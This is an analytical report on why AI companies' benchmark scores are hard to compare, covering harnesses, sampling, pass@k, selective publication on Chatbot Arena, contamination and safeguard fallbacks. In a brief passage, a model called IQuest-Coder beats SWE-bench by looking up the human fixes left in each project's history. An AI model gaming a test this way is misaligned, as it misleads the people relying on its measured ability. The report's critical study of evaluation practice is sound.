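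Companies don't seem to exploit this noise much on simple tests. When Epoch AI compared eight developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs, none of the differences was significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was only about 0.7 points. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so Epoch could have missed modest inflation at any one company, and it checked only one model from each. In an earlier exception, Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspected different settings but couldn't tell which, because reports often left out the prompt and sampling settings.

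### Settings, harnesses and hardware

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each piece from the likely options. At temperature 0 it should always choose the most likely piece, but answers still vary between runs because of small rounding differences and the way servers group requests. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0 and 31.4% at its recommended setting of 1. Temperature made no significant difference for Devstral-2, so nobody can apply a standard correction.

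Reasoning effort can matter as much. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. At low effort it produced 40% less text, which costs less, so a customer may well choose a different setting from the one used for the headline score.

Prompts used to matter more than they do now. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. As Chan pointed out, OpenAI had told GPT-4o to reason step by step and compared it with models that hadn't been told to. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others. OpenAI mentioned its method in the caption, but not that the other models were tested without it.

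For agents, the harness is often the largest factor. Epoch found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In a simple harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness in which DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. Devstral-2's lead was therefore 32.1 points in the first harness and 0.5 points in the second.

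Even the same tester can get different results from the same model after improving its software. In February 2026, Epoch overhauled its harness, test environments and limits for SWE-bench Verified, then retested the main models. Their scores rose significantly. Epoch now shows only the newer results by default, because a chart that mixed old and new results would make some of Epoch's software improvements look like progress in AI.

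Giving an agent more memory and processing power can also raise its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of memory and processor limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, most of them on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents solved tasks in ways that a smaller machine couldn't support. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed under those limits.

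On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leads below 3 points on tests like these until the setups are known to match. That rule of thumb seems about right, and it would cast doubt on quite a few of the leads that companies announce, including some of Anthropic's. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0.

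The test itself may change too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and repaired them for version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.958). Scores from the old and new versions may therefore not be comparable, even though both versions rank the agents in nearly the same order.

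### One try, ten tries or a vote

The scores above count single attempts (pass@1). Pass@k instead gives credit if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, it fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. Someone could truthfully report either 30% or 97% for the same model and task.

Real benchmarks show a smaller gap because tasks differ in difficulty. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt in R2E-Gym. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 52.9%, because many tasks were beyond it. It could be expected to solve only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, which is the relevant figure when nobody will check the result.

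Pass@k makes sense when answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof or an attack on a computer system that either works or doesn't. It's misleading for a customer who can't tell which of the ten answers is right. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think discloses that it uses pass@8 for one physics benchmark. Google applied the same rule to every model, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a physicist can't use the scores to judge how often a single answer will be right.

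Majority voting is a stricter method, in which the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, with no information about which one is right. Suppose it gets a question right 40% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The most common of 64 answers will then almost always be correct. But if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes it more likely to get the question wrong.

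Two correct pieces of code rarely match word for word, so a coding system can't choose among several attempts by looking for identical answers. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write many candidate fixes for each SWE-bench Verified task. At least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of tasks, but the system scored 57.4% when it had to pick one itself. Companies have published results of this kind next to ordinary ones. *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), a page by the coding-agent vendor Verdent, lists Anthropic's two figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 77.2% normally and 82.0% with extra parallel computing.

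### Publishing the best of 27

A company can also raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose it has 27 equally good versions and tests each one once. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high on average. For a true score of 80% and a standard error of 1.8 points, the company would publish about 83.6%. If all the versions are tested on the same 500 tasks, their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller, perhaps 2 points with run-to-run variation like Devstral-2's.

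The number 27 comes from a 2025 dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested unreleased versions under false names and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 such versions in the month before it released Llama 4, Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. The Llama 4 version that Meta put on the public leaderboard was also a special one (Willison, 2025). Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models had appeared on the site,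 as the paper discloses.

The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena, as the organization is now called, replied that the two identical copies' scores differed by no more than the margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that margin even if its two models are identical.

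Arena had a stronger point about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from choosing the best version, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note from Arena's side, argues that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and Arena says even this disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar gain of about 14 points, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the highest score among 50 equal models would be about 2.2 standard errors too high.

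The remaining disagreement is about versions that really differ. Arena said a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the best model on Arena is the one its voters like most, and with enough attempts a company can tune a model to their tastes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by an AI model instead of people. That does limit the result, though ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's.

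Access to this data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena complained that the study put the share of open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The gap is mostly a matter of definition, because the 8.8% covers only models whose developers release everything, including the training data and code. Adding the open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

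The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the point he found most interesting, that companies could hide their weaker scores. The rules have since improved, but companies can still do this. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, they may test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. When a company releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the luck in picking the version that scored best. Arena also now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from its contests. Outsiders still can't see how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on that number and for permanent publication of every score.

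### Answers in the training data

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution from that data instead of working one out. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because its tasks, and the human fixes for them, come from popular public projects that companies use for training.

Developers can search their own training data for test material. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed exact copies of test questions with their answers. It also split documents into overlapping runs of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of these runs with a test. It also looked for canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that test makers add to their files so that developers can find and exclude those files.

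All of this missed some rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. In one case, Opus 4.5 made a mistake and arrived at the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorized the answer, and published the example.

Outsiders rarely see a model's training data, so they have to test the model for signs that it has memorized the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one way to do this. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and had it prompt another model for up to 15 turns to draw out anything that model had memorized. A separate model judged how much task-specific information came out. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude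 Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Gemini output the problem and the exact code change when given only a task's identifier.

This method shows that a model has seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised its score. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to write it without having seen it. Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing the model's scores on older tasks with its scores on tasks written after its training data ends, but the newer tasks may be easier or harder for other reasons. A test set prevents the problem as long as it stays secret.

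OpenAI abandoned the benchmark for two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. To check the tests, it took 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that the task description left out.

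That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated only 5 to 10%, after examining 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve. OpenAI was slightly behind Anthropic on the benchmark when it stopped using it, so it stood to gain from declaring the test no longer useful. But its evidence also counted against its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the project's later release notes.

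Scores have kept rising. Morph, another company selling coding tools, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in September 2026. A model with that score fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. It could have memorized the answers, or it might have guessed what the hidden tests require from the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to use a different test.

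OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Pro is also much harder than Verified. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified but 52.0% on Pro. But adopting Pro doesn't standardize how companies run it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that CAIS tests every model in the same setup on the 731 public tasks, while Google runs Gemini in its own harness.

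### Does each model deserve its own harness?

AI companies can reasonably defend custom harnesses because they train their models to work with particular tools. A test with unfamiliar tools may measure a model's ability to adapt to them more than its ability to program. Brand and Denain saw models fail tasks because they couldn't call the tools correctly. DeepSeek R1 got 33% in their harness, while its developer reported 57.6% in a different one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service test through its own interface than through the standard one.

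Competitors have also confirmed this effect. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and got 57.5% in Terminus-2, a public harness, and 64.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in Terminus-2, so it led by 7.9 points when both models used that harness but by only 0.7 when OpenAI's model used Codex CLI. Anthropic put the 64.7% in its main table, which was fairer to OpenAI and less flattering to its own model.

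The defense is partly sound, since a single shared harness can badly underrate a model, but a custom harness isn't necessarily fair. A company can keep adjusting one until the benchmark score rises, and the improvement may not carry over to other work. It would help to check whether customers can use the same harness, as they can with Codex CLI or Claude Code, because a score from an internal tool doesn't describe a product they can buy. It would also help to check whether the harness improves results on tasks that the company didn't use to develop it, which launch reports seldom address.

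Testers can also use more than one harness, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch uses a simple harness for all models and adds some results from Claude Code and Codex. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives every model only a command line. That setup measures something narrower but makes the comparison cleaner.

### What a score should come with

To reproduce a score, an outsider needs to know the exact model and the version of the test, including any tasks left out. The report should also give the number of attempts, how they were combined, the reasoning effort and sampling settings, the prompt, the harness, and the limits on time, memory and internet access. If an AI model graded the answers, the report should name it. When Anthropic rewrote the grading instructions for one web-research test, GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89% on the same answers.

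Small omissions in a test's setup can invalidate the result. The Decoder reports that a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by looking up the human fixes in each project's full history, which had been left in the test environment. Epoch deletes the later history, blocks internet access, and discloses both steps on its page, along with its token limits and a dated list of changes. That page is a decent example of what companies could publish.

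Reports from 2026 meet part of this standard. The table compares two entries in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 with one in Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| | Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 89 | All 500 | Number not given |
| Attempts | 15 per task, averaged | 25 per task, averaged | 5 runs, averaged |
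| Reasoning and sampling | Maximum effort | Maximum effort, default sampling | Default settings |
| Harness | Terminus-2, which is public | Not named | An internal version of Google's Antigravity |
| Hardware limits | Given in detail | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic documents its Terminal-Bench runs very well, even naming the type of machine and explaining that it spread the runs over different times to even out temporary problems. But an outsider reading the SWE-bench entry in the same document would have to guess about the tools. Google gives the name developers use to call the model, which Anthropic's entries don't include, but nobody outside Google can run its internal harness. Google also takes most competitors' scores from their own announcements, so its comparisons depend on whatever setups those companies chose.

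Published scores still rarely include margins of error. Anthropic gave one for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench (59.27%, plus or minus 1.34 points), but its summary table for Opus 4.6 has none. Adding them would take almost no extra work, since a company that has run a test 25 times already has the data. Publishing a harness has a bigger downside, because it may contain work that competitors would like to copy. A company could keep its harness private and still report a second score from a public harness.

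Outsiders can't reproduce a score without access to the model, even if the vendor fully discloses the setup. When Anthropic prepared its comparison for Opus 4.5, it wanted to check OpenAI's Terminal-Bench score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic had the benchmark and plenty of computing power, but OpenAI hadn't yet made the model publicly available, so Anthropic published OpenAI's score and noted that it couldn't reproduce it.

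## Is the model that outsiders test the one the vendor scored?

Once a model is on sale, anyone can rerun the company's tests, but the version they test may differ from the one the company scored. A product name such as "o3" or "Claude Fable 5" covers several things that the company can change separately. These include the checkpoint and the compute budget, which limits how much the model may write, and how many times it may try, before it answers. Most products also have safeguards that screen requests, and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message. A copy of Fable 5's system prompt that someone published in June 2026 ran to about 120,000 characters, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*.

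Suppose a company reports 70% on a test and an outsider gets 60%. The company may have exaggerated, but the outsider would also get 60% if a safeguard blocked one question in seven, or perhaps if the model had less time to reason. An outsider who can't tell which of these happened has neither confirmed nor refuted the 70%.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the foundation's own test of a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, its original set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize used two compute budgets at OpenAI's direction. The preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or about 57 million per puzzle.

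Nobody outside OpenAI knows what this cost, because the company never sold the preview. ARC Prize now estimates $26 per puzzle at the lower budget and $4,560 at the higher one, based on the price of o3-pro, a later model. Its paper on the benchmark's successor, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), put the figures at $200 and $20,000. A person would do one of these puzzles for about $5.

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newly released o3, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers. The puzzles the model answered also seemed easier than the rest. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, so someone could have reported either 30% or 82% from the same run.

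ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI confirmed between the released o3 and the preview. The released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and it could also read images. Customers couldn't buy the level of computing the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but didn't train the released model on them directly. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published tests can't separate their effects.

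The relative drop was even larger on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December that o3 could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings," while every other available model scored less than 2%. Epoch tested the released model in April and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

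GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch as suggesting that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different set of problems. The older version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and the version Epoch used had 290. If the newer version kept the older problems, this change can't explain most of the gap by itself. A score of 25% on the older version means 45 correct answers, while 10% on the newer one means 29. Even if all 29 were among the older problems, the released o3 solved only 16% of those.

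OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark added to people's suspicions. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about. According to The Decoder, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

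There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, and a model that had trained on the solutions would probably have scored well above 10% in April. The April score is weaker evidence about the preview, which outsiders can no longer test. The benchmark also changed again in June 2026, when Epoch corrected 123 problems in its three lower tiers, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

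OpenAI's December scores were probably accurate for the preview, and ARC Prize had independently measured the two on its own benchmark. But they were of little use to customers, because the o3 sold in April had the same name and scored at most 53% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, compared with the preview's 87.5%. ARC Prize now calls the earlier model "o3-preview." If OpenAI had used a similar name from the start, it would have prevented much of the confusion.

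### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta has less of an excuse than OpenAI, since it had both the tested and the released versions of its model at the same time. When it released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which ranked second. That score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta's announcement did describe as an experimental chat version. Meta didn't make that version available for download. Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

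Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers, many of which were long, chatty and full of emojis. Voters did prefer these answers, so the second-place ranking was genuine, even if Meta had privately tested 27 versions beforehand, but people could learn very little from it about the model they could download.

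### Which scores belong to Fable, and which to Mythos?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two models with the same weights but different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request to Fable for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. Through the developer interface, or API, a flagged request failed with a stated reason unless the developer had turned on the fallback to Opus.

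Anthropic publishes scores for both configurations, often in the same table, and the newest ones are on its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Version and test | Mythos | Fable |
|---|---|---|
| 5: SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| 5: Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| 5: GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | Not reported |
| 5: FrontierCode (Diamond) | Not reported | 29.3% |
| 5.1: Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% |
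| 5.2: Terminal-Bench-Science | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 5.2: CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6% | Not reported |
| 5.2: FrontierCode 2.0 | Not reported | 49.1% |

The safeguards make almost no difference on ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the other attempts, the switch lowered the score on the affected ones by about 18 points (the 3.7-point overall gap divided by 0.209), though some of that could be noise.

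Accurate scores for the same weights can differ widely, as they do on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5, which has the same weights, at 93.18% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable would have ranked second on Vals AI's list with the first score and 94th with the second. The lower score is more relevant to a biologist who needs Fable itself to answer. Anthropic's 94.1% is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the weights can do, but outsiders without access to Mythos can't rerun that test.

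Anthropic also changes which configuration it reports. Its score of 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) was for Mythos 5, but the 74.2% it published in November was for Fable 5.2 with safeguards on. Mythos 5 doesn't have these safeguards, so comparing the two scores may understate the improvement from one model to the next.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, argues that the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is real because each score has a standard error of about two points. That's a little too quick, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points if their errors are independent. Anthropic's own footnote is better evidence. It attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier cyber safeguards intervened, although the benchmark, as paddo points out, isn't about cybersecurity. Anthropic used a harsher rule on two other tests, where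 Fable 5.1 got zero for any task on which the safeguards intervened.

Safety results have the same problem. In one test of attacks on Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests, so the results reported under Fable's name are mostly about Opus 4.8. When a stronger attacker tried, every successful attack involved a fallback answer, and none of the 2,826 answers from Fable itself failed. Anthropic was still right to test the product as people use it, since attackers will face the fallback too.

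### A limit that users couldn't see

In June 2026, critics objected that Fable 5 was quietly less helpful to people building advanced AI. Anthropic's documents confirm this. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), described a safeguard against "frontier LLM development," such as work on large-scale training systems or AI chips. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The methods included changing the prompt, using "steering vectors" to adjust the model's internal activity while it ran, and fine-tuning a small number of weights.

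Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). In its launch post, Anthropic explained the safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and against copying the model's abilities, but left this one out.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would help other developers build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It hid the safeguard mostly to release it sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, whereas Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives. The engineering tradeoff is real, but customers were paying for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Transformer also mentions profit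 and national security as possible motives, but argues that none of the motives justified the secrecy.

Anthropic changed the policy within days so that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and it apologized for what it called "the wrong tradeoff," according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It kept the restriction itself. The updated system card describes the new safeguard, notes the replacement in its changelog, and still mentions the "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" in a section on the model's welfare.

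For testers, the change matters more than you would guess from the 0.03%. A fallback leaves a record, so they can find the affected answers and report them separately, which they couldn't do with the hidden limit. That limit could hardly have changed a general benchmark score, but someone testing the public model on AI research might have triggered it on most tasks and concluded that the model was bad at it.

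### The app and the developer interface

Many outsiders test through the API because it's easy to automate, while most people use an app. The two can respond differently even when both run the same weights. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the claude.ai app's system prompt. A test through the API wouldn't include that fix unless the tester added similar instructions.

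This question arose in a dispute before the November 2026 US midterms. NPR reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of their answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.

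The objection is fair in principle, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. This reply is stronger if the nonprofit repeated many of the questions on the web, and did so at about the same time, because election information changes. It would have been simpler to run the whole test on the web, where voters are more likely to ask.

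### Detecting a swap from the answers

Users often suspect that a company has secretly weakened a model, as they did with Fable 5 when it returned in July after a period of US export controls. According to paddo, a rerun by an outside group, BridgeBench, showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A rerun can detect that kind of fallback, but it can't show that the weights are identical, because a slightly altered model may get the same score.

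Statistical tests can be more sensitive because they compare the answers, whether or not they are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Their statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are between the two sets.

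Suppose the reference model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and the API answers yes 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two API answers match with probability 0.5, as do a reference answer and an API answer. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and it would be zero if both answered yes equally often. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts agree. The tester then checks whether the discrepancy is larger than chance would produce if both sets of answers came from the reference model.

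With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test typically caught about three in four altered models (a median power of 77.4%). The alterations included fine-tuning a model and storing its weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial API endpoints (a provider's version of a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. At the usual 5% false alarm rate, one or two of 31 unaltered endpoints would fail by chance, so chance is very unlikely to explain all eleven.

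When the test finds a different distribution, it doesn't show what the provider changed or whether the model got worse. It also needs a trustworthy reference copy, which outsiders have for Llama but not for GPT or Claude. With a closed model, they can save answers on launch day and compare them with later ones. This may reveal a change after launch, but it can't show whether the company scored the model it launched.

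Occasional substitution is much harder to catch than a complete swap. If a provider sends a random 5% of requests to a cheaper model, the squared discrepancy shrinks to 1/400 of what a complete swap would produce. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests using only the text of the answers have trouble detecting random substitution and small changes to a model. The probabilities that the model assigns to each token help, but many companies don't provide them. Fable's fallbacks are easier to detect because they depend on the topic, so a set of biology questions would reveal them quickly, though a set of poetry prompts might never do so. Stronger proof of which model ran would have to come from the hardware, which a later section covers.

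### What a dated name can fix

Many AI companies give developers a dated identifier for each checkpoint. These identifiers let developers choose between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same product name. If a company publishes the identifier next to a score and keeps that checkpoint available, outsiders at least know which one to request. An identifier would also have shown readers which version of GPT-4 Anthropic compared with Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

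A date in a model's name doesn't cover changes to the rest of the product. Anthropic's launch post gives Fable 5's API name as claude-fable-5, with no date, but adding one wouldn't have recorded the changes to its safeguards. Anthropic has since revised the biology safeguards, and flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Someone who reran Vals AI's GPQA test with this fallback on could therefore get a different score even though the Fable weights were the same.

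It would help more if each answer came with a record of the checkpoint, reasoning effort, safeguard version and any fallback. Anthropic's API already reports fallbacks this way. Companies may not want to describe their safeguards in detail, since that could help people get around them, but a version number would reveal very little. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to label its answers correctly.

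Even a precise identifier doesn't help outsiders test a model that the company doesn't offer. Meta's experimental Maverick had a date in its name, and the name "o3-preview" is clear, but customers couldn't get either model.

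## What can outsiders learn about a model that only approved partners may use?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available, but it published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first system card for a model that wasn't commercially available. Most people who wanted to judge the model had to rely on such documents, on reports from the few organizations with access, or on experiments with other models.

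The claim that drew the most attention was about computer security. Anthropic said on its *Project Glasswing* page (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system or take control of it. Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and outsiders got much better evidence about the exploits.

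### Who got access, and when

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early access. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also joined. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic later widened access in steps.

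| Date in 2026 | Who could use what |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries, if they met its security requirements |
| June 9 | Anyone could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards; existing partners got Mythos 5 |
| After June 9 | Mythos 5 became unavailable under US export controls, then returned for a set of US organizations |
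| August 21 | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| October 6 | Security professionals could apply for one of three access tiers |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the 150 new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Keeping the list private may protect the partners, but outsiders then don't know whom to ask for a second opinion.

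The August step gave customers the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that misuse is most likely when people can prompt a model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches can't ask for an exploit. This is a sensible way to share the benefits, but these customers can only check how well the model finds flaws in their own code, not whether it has the offensive skills that led Anthropic to restrict it.

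In October, existing Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. Vetted security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic sells from $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the Preview's price.

OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's program after enrolling in OpenAI's. Axios points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most capable tools, a power AI companies didn't have before.

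### How many of the flaws had people checked?

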